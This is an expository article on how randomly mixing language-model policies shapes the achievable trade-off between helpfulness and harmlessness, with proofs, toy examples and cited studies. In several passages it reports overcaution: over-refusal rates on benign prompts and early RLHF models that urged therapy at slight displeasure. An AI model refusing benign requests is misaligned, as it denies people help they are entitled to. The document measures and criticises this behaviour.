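# Random mixing of policies and the trade-offs a language model can reach between helpfulness and harmlessness

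## Policies, value pairs and the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness

For a language model, a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response to each prompt. A random mixture of policies draws one of several policies at random and follows it for the whole response. The idea comes from the study of decisions with more than one objective. It applies to language models because the companies that build assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude want them to help the person who asks but not to help anyone do harm, and these aims sometimes conflict. Choosing at random between a bolder policy and a more cautious one is a simple way to get behaviour that is, on average, between the two.

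### How a language model produces a response

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. For example, if the first token of a two-token reply has probability 0.5 and the second has probability 0.4 given the first, the reply has probability 0.2.

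Decoding then turns these probabilities into text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token each time, so the same prompt yields the same response, apart from small hardware effects. Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, after a setting called the temperature has sharpened or flattened the probabilities, so the same prompt can yield different responses. The policy is therefore the model together with its decoding rule, and studies differ in the rule they use. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, audited 21 models with downloadable weights and decoded greedily so that others could reproduce the results. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, generated four responses to each prompt and graded each separately. A greedy audit describes a deterministic policy, which always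 gives the same response to the same prompt, even if the public uses the same model with sampling.

A refusal such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" is a string of tokens with a probability, just like a full answer or anything in between. Suppose that on a borderline chemistry question a model assigns probability 0.7 to responses that answer in full, 0.2 to responses that offer only general safety information, and 0.1 to refusals. Under sampling, one in ten people who ask the question will get a refusal, on average. Under greedy decoding, either all of them will or none will. OpenAI calls the second kind of response, a partial answer that gives only the help judged safe, a "safe completion". Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to choose between a direct answer, a safe completion, and a refusal that points the user elsewhere.

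### Where the pairing comes from

In 2021 Askell and colleagues at Anthropic proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues mostly set honesty aside and trained for the other two. They chose not to define either word, leaving that to the crowdworkers who compared responses. Some workers asked a model for help with ordinary text tasks and picked the more helpful of two replies. Others tried to provoke bad behaviour (red-teaming) and picked the more harmful reply. The first round produced about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness.

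The team used these comparisons to train a preference model, a second network that scores responses to predict which of two a person would choose. They then used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model toward responses with high scores. Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted, as a preference model that had learned mainly one did much worse than chance at judging the other.

But some of that conflict came from how the team collected its data. Early policies told users to seek therapy at the slightest sign of displeasure, which Bai and colleagues traced to the data. A bare "I can't answer that" was probably enough for a very good score on red-teaming prompts, and because workers had always picked the worse reply, the data contained little about what a good reply to a harmful request would look like. Larger preference models also handled both goals better at once. The trade-off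 therefore depends on the model and on how people collect the data, so a curve measured in one setting may not hold in another.

A later Anthropic paper, *Constitutional AI* (2022), compares models trained only on helpfulness data with models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data, and finds the latter significantly more harmless. One model of each kind would make a natural pair for a random mixture.

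### Value pairs

Let $D$ be the prompt distribution, which says how often each prompt $x$ turns up, and let $\pi(y \mid x)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. Two reward functions score each response: $r_1(x,y)$ for helpfulness and $r_2(x,y)$ for harmlessness, higher being better in both cases. The value of the policy on objective $i$ is its average score,

$$V_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r_i(x,y)\,] = \sum_x D(x) \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r_i(x,y), \qquad i = 1, 2,$$

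and the value pair is $(V_1(\pi), V_2(\pi))$. This is a standard way to set the problem up. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, likewise treat a language model as a stochastic policy over finite sets of prompts and outputs.

In a toy case, four in five prompts are benign, one in five is risky, and the model can only answer or refuse. A refusal scores 0 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness. An answer scores 1 for helpfulness, and its harmlessness score is 1 on a benign prompt and 0 on a risky one.

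| Policy | Helpfulness $V_1$ | Harmlessness $V_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Refuse only risky prompts | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Refuse only benign prompts | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Refuse everything | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Answer benign prompts; toss a fair coin on risky ones | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The first four rows list every deterministic policy. The last row is a stochastic policy, which may give different responses to the same prompt, each with a set probability. It is also a random mixture, because choosing "answer everything" or "refuse only risky prompts" with equal chance and following the chosen policy gives the same response probabilities.

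One value pair dominates another if it is at least as high on both objectives and higher on at least one. For example, the pair for refusing only risky prompts, (0.8, 1.0), dominates the pair for refusing everything, (0.0, 1.0). The achievable set for a class of policies contains every value pair that some policy in the class attains. Its Pareto front contains the achievable pairs that no other achievable pair dominates. For the four deterministic policies, the front consists of (1.0, 0.8) and (0.8, 1.0). Neither of these pairs dominates the coin-tossing policy's pair or is dominated by it.

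A front depends on which candidates are compared. Al Hasan and Biswas draw one through their 21 models. If a model is on it, none of the other 20 does better on both measures, though a policy outside the set might.

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which an agent has three actions, worth (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). None dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. These three points do not form a convex set, because the segment between the first two, called the chord, passes through (1.5, 1.5), which is not one of them. Their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them, is the triangle with the three points as corners, including its interior.

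Roijers and colleagues use "convex hull" in a narrower sense, common in their field, to mean only the policies that maximize some weighted sum of the objectives. In that sense, (3, 0) and (0, 3) belong to the hull but (1, 1) does not. The geometric sense is more useful for random mixing, because mixing two policies can produce any value pair on the chord between theirs.

The example also shows why random mixing is useful. If only deterministic policies are allowed, someone who wants some helpfulness and some harmlessness has a good reason to choose (1, 1). If random policies are also allowed, that reason disappears, at least on average, because an even mixture of the other two actions gives (1.5, 1.5).

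### How the two scores are measured

The discussion above takes $r_1$ and $r_2$ as given. In practice, someone has to produce these numbers, and the method they use affects what mixing appears to achieve.

During training, the scores usually come from preference models, or reward models more generally, and have no natural zero. In Bai and colleagues' system, only differences between scores are meaningful. If one response scores $\Delta$ more than another, the predicted chance that a person prefers it is $1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$, so a gap of 1 corresponds to about 73%. They admitted that there was "no good reason" to use the raw score as the reward, beyond precedent and simplicity, and suspected that it might be better to penalise bad behaviour more heavily.

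If we take the square root of every score in the three-action example, the order of the responses on each objective stays the same, but the even mixture of the two extremes now averages about (0.87, 0.87) and no longer beats the middle response at (1, 1). Two people can therefore agree about which response is better in every comparison and still disagree about whether a coin toss between the extremes is better than the middle response.

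In practice, too, a mixture of two extreme policies can score worse on both objectives than a single policy between them. Li and colleagues trained versions of Mistral-7B, a small open model, and scored them for helpfulness and safety on a public dataset of safety-related preferences. Training for helpfulness alone gave scores of (9.52, −11.77), and training for safety alone gave (−7.21, 13.05). Choosing between those two versions with a fair coin would average roughly (1.2, 0.6). The model scored higher on both objectives before any reinforcement learning, at (2.33, 1.78), and the team's own method of balancing the objectives reached (7.48, 7.92).

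Developers now often use another language model to judge responses. In the OpenAI study, a reasoning model marked each response safe or unsafe and rated its helpfulness from 1 to 4. Yuan and colleagues then averaged helpfulness over the safe responses only, so that a dangerous answer got no credit for being useful. The resulting figure is not $V_1$, and it does not change linearly with the mixing probability. Suppose policy A is safe half the time and its safe responses average 4, while policy B is always safe and averages 2. Choosing between them with a fair coin gives a safe response 75% of the time, but only a third of those safe responses come from A, so their average helpfulness is 2.67 rather than 3.

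Rates over fixed sets of prompts avoid this problem. Al Hasan and Biswas define the over-refusal rate as the probability that a model refuses a benign prompt, and the harmful-compliance rate as the probability that it produces unsafe content when given a toxic one. Lower is better for both, so subtracting each from 1 gives a value pair of the usual kind, with each objective averaged over its own prompts. The benign prompts often come from collections such as XSTest and OR-Bench, which *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) describes as sets of safe requests that look risky.

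Developers publish similar figures. Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% of requests that break the company's rules, compared with 97.27% for the previous model. It lists refusals of benign requests separately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model rarely refused benign requests, but that its harmless response rate in single exchanges was slightly lower than that of Claude Opus 5.

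It isn't always clear what counts as a refusal. Human raters for *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) were told to include responses that dwell on risks and give off-target advice, even if they never decline. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test on biological research prompts, uses three model judges and five classes, from full compliance to no usable response. Its overall refusal rate is 30.2% or 47.3%, depending mainly on whether partial compliance counts as refusal. Harm is even harder to judge consistently. When Al Hasan and Biswas compared two judge models from different families, the over-refusal figures were nearly the same, but the verdicts on harmful compliance varied substantially. Human labels are not fully reliable either. In 2022, Anthropic's researchers agreed with their own crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. A small measured gain in harmlessness may therefore be due to the choice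 of judge.

### What random mixing might add

In the toy case, drawing policies at random can reach a value pair, (0.9, 0.9), that none of the four deterministic policies reaches. But that case has only two prompts and two responses. A deployed assistant receives a huge variety of prompts and can already treat them differently without randomizing, so it is unclear how much random mixing would add, even where it does add something.

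Random mixing may also be undesirable in a deployed model. Roijers and colleagues see no reason to rule out stochastic policies in most applications, but they make an exception for cases such as a patient's treatment, where flipping a coin may be inappropriate. Value pairs don't capture this objection, because an average over prompts and responses is the same whoever gets the bad outcome. In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) similarly criticize current evaluation because a high mean score can hide rare but severe failures. The medical case also differs from that of a language model, since a user who gets a refusal can send the same prompt again, while a patient gets only one treatment.

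## Why random mixing makes the achievable set convex

In the toy case, an even mixture of two policies had a value pair halfway between theirs. For any two policies and any mixing probability, the mixture's value pair lies on the line segment between theirs, because a policy's average score is linear in its response probabilities. The achievable set for stochastic policies is therefore convex. The proof takes a few lines when the model gives one response to each prompt, and a change of variables extends it to longer interactions.

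### The proof for single responses

Suppose that a random mixture uses policy A with probability $\alpha$ and policy B otherwise. Prompt $x$ can get response $y$ in two ways. Either the draw picks A and A gives $y$, or the draw picks B and B gives $y$. The mixture's response probabilities are therefore

$$\pi_\alpha(y \mid x) = \alpha\,\pi_A(y \mid x) + (1-\alpha)\,\pi_B(y \mid x).$$

Substituting these into the definition of value gives

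$$V_i(\pi_\alpha) = \sum_x D(x) \sum_y \big[\alpha\,\pi_A(y \mid x) + (1-\alpha)\,\pi_B(y \mid x)\big]\, r_i(x,y) = \alpha V_i(\pi_A) + (1-\alpha) V_i(\pi_B).$$

The same $\alpha$ applies to both objectives, so the mixture's value pair is $\alpha V(\pi_A) + (1-\alpha)V(\pi_B)$. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, this pair covers the whole line segment between the two original pairs. The mixture is itself a stochastic policy, so the set of value pairs that stochastic policies can achieve contains the line segment between any two of its points and is therefore convex.

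The proof holds whatever the scores measure and however strongly the objectives conflict, but it requires each value to be a plain average and both policies to face the same prompts. If users reworded their questions in response to a cautious policy, $D$ would depend on the policy, and the mixture's value pair might not lie on the chord.

The result would be of little use with only one objective, because a mixture's score is an average of its two policies' scores and can't exceed the higher one. Roijers and colleagues state more generally that when decisions take many steps and a single reward adds up over time, some deterministic policy is at least as good as every other policy. With two objectives, A may be more helpful and B more harmless. Neither is then better on both, and the points between them are new options.

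*Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (Feinstein, Kováčová and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of random mixing. An agent goes left or right once. From the next step on, it incurs a penalty of 1 per step, on the first objective if it went left and on the second if it went right. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$ per step, the only two deterministic policies have total penalties of (9, 0) and (0, 9). Choosing between them with a fair coin gives expected penalties of (4.5, 4.5). No deterministic policy attains this pair, and no policy of any kind can lower one of its penalties without raising the other.

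### Why the corners are deterministic

If responses have a maximum length, a language model can produce only finitely many of them. Suppose there are also finitely many prompts. A deterministic policy assigns one response to each prompt, so with $m$ prompts and $k$ possible responses, there are $k^m$ deterministic policies.

Every stochastic policy $\pi$ is equivalent to a random mixture of these tables. To see this, imagine filling in a table before any prompt arrives, drawing the response for each prompt $x$ independently with the probabilities $\pi(\cdot \mid x)$. A particular table $f$ comes up with probability

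$$w(f) = \prod_x \pi(f(x) \mid x).$$

The chance that the finished table has response $y$ next to prompt $x$ is just $\pi(y \mid x)$. Following the table therefore gives each prompt the same response probabilities as following $\pi$, and by linearity

$$V(\pi) = \sum_f w(f)\, V(f).$$

So the achievable set for stochastic policies is the convex hull of the deterministic policies' value pairs. The convex hull of finitely many points in the plane is a polygon (or, in degenerate cases, a segment or a single point), and its corners are among the original points. Every corner of the achievable set is therefore the value pair of a deterministic policy, though a deterministic policy's pair may also lie on an edge or inside the polygon.

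In the toy case of benign and risky prompts, the polygon is a parallelogram with the four deterministic policies at its corners. Only the side between "answer everything" and "refuse only risky prompts" is on the Pareto front.

### When a mixture beats a partial answer

Suppose a risky prompt has three possible responses, each scored on helpfulness and then harmlessness. Refusing scores (0, 1), complying scores (1, 0), and a partial answer scores (0.4, 0.4). An even mixture of refusing and complying scores (0.5, 0.5), which dominates the partial answer. So does any other mixture of the two in which the probability of complying is between 0.4 and 0.6.

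If a better partial answer scores (0.7, 0.7), it dominates the even mixture and every other mixture that complies with probability between 0.3 and 0.7. The achievable set is then a triangle with the partial answer at its outer corner. Its Pareto front consists of two line segments, one connecting refusal to the partial answer and the other connecting the partial answer to compliance. No mixture dominates the partial answer.

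Mixtures of refusing and complying lie on the line segment between them, where the helpfulness and harmlessness scores add up to 1. Some mixture dominates the partial answer if its scores add up to less than 1, but none does if they add up to more. Mixing therefore beats a deterministic option only when that option falls below the line segment between two others.

Mixing can fill gaps even when there is no dent. Suppose the partial answer scores (0.7, 0.7) and a company requires an average harmlessness of at least 0.85. Refusing is the only deterministic policy that qualifies, and its helpfulness is 0. An even mixture of refusing and the partial answer scores (0.35, 0.85), which meets the requirement.

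In *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008) study how to check that an automated system meets several requirements at once. For example, raising the chance that a server always replies to one client may lower that chance for another. In another of their examples, a controller has three actions, which reach two targets with probabilities (0.6, 0), (0, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.5). The third action lies well beyond the line segment between the other two, so it forms a corner of the front rather than a dent. The controller can still get any weighted average of the three pairs by choosing among the actions at random.

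Whether randomizing is worthwhile also depends on how someone combines the two averages. Roijers and colleagues point out that the best policy may have to be stochastic if the overall goal is a nonlinear function of the values. For example, someone might want to make the smaller of the two averages as large as possible. With a partial answer at (0.4, 0.4), the best deterministic policy achieves 0.4 and the coin toss achieves 0.5. (The coin toss does this even though each individual response scores 0 on one of the objectives.)

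Randomizing does not help someone who ranks the objectives strictly, for example by putting harmlessness first and using helpfulness only to break ties. Main and Randour (2025), in *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients*, prove that in this case, for any stochastic policy, some deterministic policy is at least as good, provided all the averages are finite. They conclude that in many settings randomization is useful only for balancing objectives against each other.

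### Decisions with several steps

A language model makes a series of decisions when it holds a conversation or uses software tools, and each decision affects what comes next. The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process. At each step, the policy chooses an action, and the current state and the action determine the probabilities of the next state. In a conversation, the state could be the text so far and the action the next response.

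When a policy acts over several steps, its value may not be linear in the probabilities it uses at each step. Suppose that harm occurs only if an assistant gives two bold answers in a row. Policy A is bold both times and policy B is cautious both times. If one fair coin toss at the start picks the policy for both answers, harm occurs half the time. If a separate toss picks the policy before each answer, harm occurs a quarter of the time. The first procedure is a random mixture, so its value pair is halfway between those of A and B. The second is a different policy, and its value pair may be elsewhere.

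Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, shows the same difficulty in a two-step example, where the formula for the policy's value contains the product of its two action probabilities. Linearity returns if we describe a policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there. This description is the policy's occupancy measure:

$$\mu^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr\nolimits^\pi(s_t = s,\ a_t = a).$$

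Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, which is at least 0 and less than 1, gives later steps less weight. If $r_i(s,a)$ is the average immediate reward for objective $i$ when the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, the value is

$$V_i(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \mu^\pi(s,a)\, r_i(s,a).$$

The earlier proof also works with occupancy measures in place of response probabilities. If we choose A with probability $\alpha$ at the start and B otherwise, the probability of any state and action at any step is the weighted average of their probabilities under A and B. The mixture's occupancy measure is therefore $\alpha\mu^A + (1-\alpha)\mu^B$, and its value pair is again on the chord.

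Not every list of non-negative numbers is an occupancy measure. The numbers must balance, because the process can spend time in a state only if it starts there or arrives from somewhere else. If $p_0(s')$ is the probability of starting in state $s'$ and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of moving there from $s$ after action $a$, every state $s'$ must satisfy

$$\sum_a \mu(s',a) = p_0(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \mu(s,a).$$

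With finitely many states and actions, these equations define a polytope, a shape that generalizes the polygon to any number of dimensions. Its corners correspond to deterministic policies that depend only on the current state. Because value is linear in the occupancy measure, the achievable set for two objectives is again a polygon with deterministic policies at its corners.

We can also recover a policy from an occupancy measure. In state $s$, the policy takes action $a$ with probability $\mu(s,a) / \sum_b \mu(s,b)$. Random choices along the way can therefore replace a single draw at the start. In the example of the bold assistant, the equivalent policy tosses a coin for the first answer and then gives a second answer of the same kind, which it can do because the state includes the first answer.

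The probabilities used along the way are not always equal to the mixing probability. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, derive the conversion for problems where the objectives are average costs per step over the long run. Suppose that two deterministic policies differ in only one state. One policy spends 30% of its time in that state and the other spends 10%. To land halfway between them, a policy that randomizes whenever it visits the state must take the first policy's action with probability

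$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.3}{0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.75.$$

A fair coin in that state would land closer to the other policy.

It is often simpler to draw a policy at random at the start, as reinforcement learning researchers have done with "mixture policies" for tasks that come in separate episodes. They train several deterministic policies, each on a different weighting of the objectives, and then draw one for each episode. The mixture can match a user's preferred trade-off more closely than any single trained policy.

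### How many policies a mixture needs

The construction with tables could involve a mixture of a vast number of deterministic policies. Main and Randour note that, in a process that never ends, a policy that tosses a coin at every step corresponds to a mixture of uncountably many deterministic policies, infinitely many of which need unlimited memory. They ask how much of this randomness is necessary if only the average payoff on each objective matters.

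Their introductory example is a person commuting to work during a rail strike. The commuter can cycle or try to take a train, which may well be delayed, and wants both a high chance of arriving within 40 minutes and a low average travel time. The deterministic policies include always cycling, always waiting for a train, and trying for a train a fixed number of times before cycling. None of them gives both a more than 90% chance of arriving on time and an average travel time under 27 minutes. The commuter can achieve both by mixing two of these policies, deciding at random before leaving home whether to keep waiting for a train or to try twice and then cycle.

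Main and Randour prove more generally that if every policy has a finite average payoff on each of $d$ objectives, a mixture of at most $d+1$ deterministic policies can match any policy's average payoffs exactly. For two objectives, the mixture needs at most three deterministic policies. Scores with fixed upper and lower limits, such as a judge's rating from 0 to 1, always have finite averages.

The number $d+1$ comes from Carathéodory's theorem in geometry. In the plane, the idea is that we can cut any polygon into triangles by drawing lines between its corners. Every point of the polygon is in one of these triangles, so it is a weighted average of at most three corners.

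Some points need a mix of three policies. In the example with the better partial answer, the pair (0.5, 0.6) is inside the triangle, and the only way to reach it is to refuse with probability 0.425, comply with probability 0.325 and give the partial answer with probability 0.25. But there is no reason to do this, because the partial answer alone scores higher on both measures, at (0.7, 0.7).

Any pair of scores on the Pareto front can be reached by mixing at most two policies. The pair must lie on the polygon's boundary, since both scores can be improved slightly from any interior point. There is therefore a straight line that touches the polygon at this pair and has the whole polygon on one side. A mixture that gives any probability to a policy off the line has average scores off the line too, because no policy lies on the other side to offset it. All the policies in a mixture that reaches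 the pair must therefore lie on the line, and any point between others on a line is an average of two of them. Luo and Pappas give the general version for their setting, in which $K$ objectives need at most $K$ deterministic policies.

Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, prove that the deterministic policies at neighbouring corners of the front differ in only one state, except in cases that require an exact coincidence in the rewards or transition probabilities. Their algorithm uses this result to find the front. It finds a first corner by solving an ordinary problem with one objective, then looks for the next corners only among policies that differ from that corner's policy in one state.

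Luo and Pappas also conclude that, in their average-cost problems, a policy on an edge of the front needs to randomize in only one state. The toy case fits this pattern, because "answer everything" and "refuse only risky prompts" treat benign prompts identically, so a mixture of the two randomizes only on risky ones. If each prompt counts as a separate state and gets a single response, a policy on the front usually needs to randomize on at most one prompt, however many there are.

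Finding the right pair of policies can still be hard, because the front may have very many corners. Etessami and colleagues construct problems with $n$ states and two objectives in which the number of corners grows at least as fast as $n^{c \log n}$ for some positive constant $c$. This is faster than any fixed power of $n$, so no algorithm can list all the corners of every front in time polynomial in the size of the problem. However, for any tolerance $\varepsilon$, they can approximate the front in time polynomial in the size of the problem and $1/\varepsilon$. They compute a list of achievable pairs such that every achievable pair has a match on the list that it beats by at most a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ on either objective.

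### Where the result stops

Everything so far assumes that the averages exist. If a reward can add up without limit in both directions, some runs may total plus infinity and others minus infinity, and then the average is undefined. Main and Randour exclude such cases. When the averages are well defined but may be infinite, they prove the weaker result that mixtures of finitely many deterministic policies can come as close as desired to any policy's average payoffs but may not match them. Even when all the averages are finite, a process that never ends may have an achievable set with a curved boundary instead of a polygon. None of this applies to a language model whose responses have limited length and whose scores lie between fixed limits.

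A more relevant restriction is on what the policy can take into account. Grand-Clément describes an agent that repeatedly chooses between two actions until one works. Its environment has two models. In the first, action 1 gives a return of 1 and action 2 wastes a turn. In the second, action 2 gives a return of 4 and action 1 wastes a turn. Each wasted turn halves the return. The two objectives are the average returns under the two models.

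Suppose that the agent must take action 1 with the same probability at every turn. Always taking action 1 gives (1, 0), and always taking action 2 gives (0, 4). An even mixture of these policies would give (0.5, 2), but no fixed probability gives that pair. To average 0.5 in the first model, the agent has to take action 1 a third of the time, which gives 3.2 in the second model. The achievable set for these policies is therefore a curve that is not convex. A random mixture has to stick with the policy drawn at the start, which this agent can't do because it has to treat every turn alike.

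The missing pair matters little here, because (0.5, 3.2) dominates it. Memory helps more than mixing in this example, because an agent that tries action 2 once and then switches to action 1 gets (0.5, 4). If policies may depend on the full history, the achievable set is convex again, and Grand-Clément proves this for any number of models. If the models share transition probabilities and differ only in their rewards, the set is convex even without memory.

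The proof constructs a policy that reproduces a random mixture step by step. At each step, this policy averages the action probabilities of A and B, giving more weight to whichever was more likely to have taken the actions so far. For example, if the draw between A and B is even and A was nine times as likely as B to produce the first few words of a response, A gets 90% of the weight in choosing the next word. A language model reads the whole text so far, so in principle it has the information this construction needs.

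Another restriction appears when someone wants a particular value pair for each starting state. A second example from Feinstein and colleagues has two states, which we can call red and blue. The agent's actions don't affect how the process moves between them. At each step, going left has a cost of 1 on the first objective, and going right has a cost of 1 on the second. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, always going left has a total cost of (10, 0) from either state, and always going right has a total cost of (0, 10).

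Now suppose that someone wants costs of (10, 0) when the process starts in red and (0, 10) when it starts in blue. Each pair is attainable separately, but a single policy cannot achieve both if it depends only on the current state and the time. The process may reach the same state from either start, and the policy would then have to go left in one case and right in the other. A policy that also depends on the starting state can achieve both. A language model's policy normally can depend on the starting state, because the prompt remains in the text the model reads while it writes the response. The model can therefore aim for a different value pair on each prompt, and does not have to use the same mixing probability for all of them.

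## What deterministic policies reach when there are many prompts

A deterministic policy responds to a given prompt the same way every time, but it can answer some prompts and refuse others. In the toy case, no deterministic policy reached (0.9, 0.9), halfway between "answer everything" and "refuse only risky prompts", because all the risky requests counted as one prompt. If the risky requests are instead split evenly between two prompts, a policy that answers one and refuses the other scores exactly (0.9, 0.9). With a thousand equally frequent risky prompts, deterministic policies reach 1,001 evenly spaced points on the chord, so every point on the chord is very close to one they can reach.

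A deterministic policy can also fill dents in the trade-off curve by responding differently to different prompts. In an earlier example, a coin toss between refusing and complying scored (0.5, 0.5) and beat a partial answer worth (0.4, 0.4). If many equally frequent prompts have these same three responses, a deterministic policy can comply with half of them and refuse the other half, which also averages (0.5, 0.5). How much random mixing can still add depends on the share of traffic that a single prompt accounts for.

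### At most one prompt needs a coin toss

Suppose a developer wants the highest average helpfulness subject to a safety constraint, here a maximum $b$ for average harm. There are $N$ prompts, $c(x,y)$ is the harm that response $y$ to prompt $x$ does, and the unknowns are the response probabilities. The problem is to maximize average helpfulness, $V_1(\pi)$, subject to

$$\sum_x D(x) \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, c(x,y) \le b, \qquad \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) = 1 \ \text{ for every } x, \qquad \pi(y \mid x) \ge 0.$$

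This is a linear program, because the objective and constraints are all linear. If any policy meets the harm limit, some optimal solution lies at a corner of the set of policies that meet it. At a corner, the number of non-zero unknowns is at most the number of constraints, not counting the requirement that probabilities can't be negative. If there were more, we could shift them slightly in some direction, and also in the opposite direction, without breaking any constraint. The solution would then lie in the middle of a line segment within the set, so it couldn't be a corner.

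There are $N+1$ constraints, one for each prompt and one for harm. Every prompt needs at least one response with positive probability, which accounts for $N$ of the non-zero unknowns. Only one more unknown can be non-zero, so at most one prompt can have two responses with positive probability. *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) uses the same counting argument for a decision process whose goal is a measure of risk, and concludes that an optimal policy randomizes in at most one state.

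The harm limit cuts through the set of all policies. Each new corner lies where the cut crosses an edge between two deterministic policies that differ on a single prompt.

Each further constraint can require one more randomization. A developer with separate limits for medical and chemical harm might need to randomize on two prompts, or among three responses to one prompt. *Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (2024) gives a similar result for trials that change the chance of each treatment as results come in: some optimal policy needs no more random actions than there are constraints. The earlier limit on the size of a mixture also applies here. *Discounted continuous-time constrained Markov decision processes in Polish spaces* (2012) proves that $K+1$ policies are enough for $K$ constraints, even when the possible states form a continuum.

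The policy becomes deterministic if it always gives the safer of the two responses on the one prompt where it randomizes. Average harm then falls, so the policy still meets the limit. If this prompt makes up a share $s$ of traffic, the riskier response is more helpful by $\Delta$, and the policy was giving that response with probability $q$, then average helpfulness falls by $qs\Delta$, which is less than $s\Delta$. The best deterministic policy is therefore within $s\Delta$ of the best stochastic policy.

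### An example with ten prompts

Suppose a model receives ten prompts equally often and can either answer or refuse each one. Refusing gives no help and does no harm. Answering prompt $i$ gives helpfulness 1 and harm $i/10$. Average harm across the prompts may not exceed 0.25.

All answers are equally helpful, so the best policy answers the least harmful prompts first. Answering the first six produces an average harm of $(0.1 + 0.2 + \dots + 0.6)/10 = 0.21$. Always answering the seventh would add 0.07, but only 0.04 remains under the limit, so the best stochastic policy answers it with probability $0.04/0.07 = 4/7$. Its average helpfulness is $(6 + 4/7)/10$, or about 0.657. No deterministic policy can answer seven prompts, because even the seven least harmful would produce an average harm of 0.28. The best deterministic policy therefore has an average helpfulness of 0.6, which is about 0.057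 lower and within the bound of 0.1.

With more prompts, the difference soon becomes negligible. The table gives the results for $N$ equally frequent prompts, where answering prompt $i$ does harm $i/N$ and the limit is still 0.25.

| Prompts | Best deterministic policy | Best stochastic policy | Difference | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.600 | 0.657 | 0.057 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.700 | 0.702 | 0.002 | 0.01 |
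| 1,000 | 0.7060 | 0.7066 | 0.0006 | 0.001 |

The difference for 100 prompts is well below the bound because answering the first 70 happens to use nearly all of the harm limit, 0.2485 out of 0.25.

This is a version of the knapsack problem, which is to pack a bag of limited capacity with items of different sizes and values. The answered prompts are the items, harm is size and helpfulness is value. A simple rule is to pack items in order of value per unit of size and stop when the next one doesn't fit. *Integrality Gaps of Linear and Semi-definite Programming Relaxations for Knapsack* (2010) describes as folklore the result that packing fractions of items beats this rule by at most the value of one item. The one-prompt bound has the same form. *The colored knapsack problem* (2026) shows that when the items' colours are also restricted, some optimal solution has at most two fractional items.

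Allowing partial answers changes little. *On the Approximability of Budget Feasible Mechanisms* (2010) covers the case where each item (here, a prompt) comes in several versions (here, responses), and proves that some optimal fractional solution mixes versions of only one item, and only two versions of it. The packing rule then starts with the safest response to every prompt and ignores any response that a mixture of two others beats. It switches to more helpful responses in order of how much helpfulness each switch adds per unit of extra harm, starting with the highest.

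*Multiple-Choice Knapsack with Small Items* (2026) proves that the deterministic choice where this rule stops is optimal for the capacity it uses. In the ten-prompt example, no policy, random or not, can score above 0.6 with an average harm of 0.21 or less. The deterministic policy loses some helpfulness only because it leaves the last 0.04 of the harm limit unused.

The optimum can also be described using a penalty on harm. With a penalty of $10/7$ per unit, answering prompt $i$ has a net value of $1 - i/7$, which is positive for the first six prompts, zero for the seventh and negative for the rest. The best policy randomizes only on the seventh, where answering and refusing tie. In *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) find the same pattern in classifiers that must treat groups of people similarly. At least one optimal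 classifier randomizes only among labels that tie for the best score. Earlier studies usually assumed that scores vary continuously, so that ties have probability zero, but Zhang and colleagues point out that this assumption may fail when the data are discrete.

### When no prompt has any weight of its own

As the number of prompts grows, both of the best scores in the table approach the square root of one half, about 0.707. This is the exact best score when the prompts form a continuum with harm uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A policy that answers every prompt with harm below that value has an average harm of exactly 0.25, the most allowed, so randomizing cannot improve its score.

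A general theorem covers such cases, including those with many steps. Feinberg and Piunovskiy (2018), in *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs*, call a Markov decision process atomless if no single starting state has positive probability and no action leads to any single next state with positive probability. They prove that for every policy in an atomless process, there is a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state and has the same value vector (the value pair generalized to any finite number of objectives). The theorem requires bounded rewards, discounting and a fixed starting distribution.

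Random mixing therefore adds nothing to the achievable set of an atomless process, though it can enlarge that of a finite one. This result needs both parts of the definition. For example, if every conversation opened with the same message, a policy could not vary its first response with the opening.

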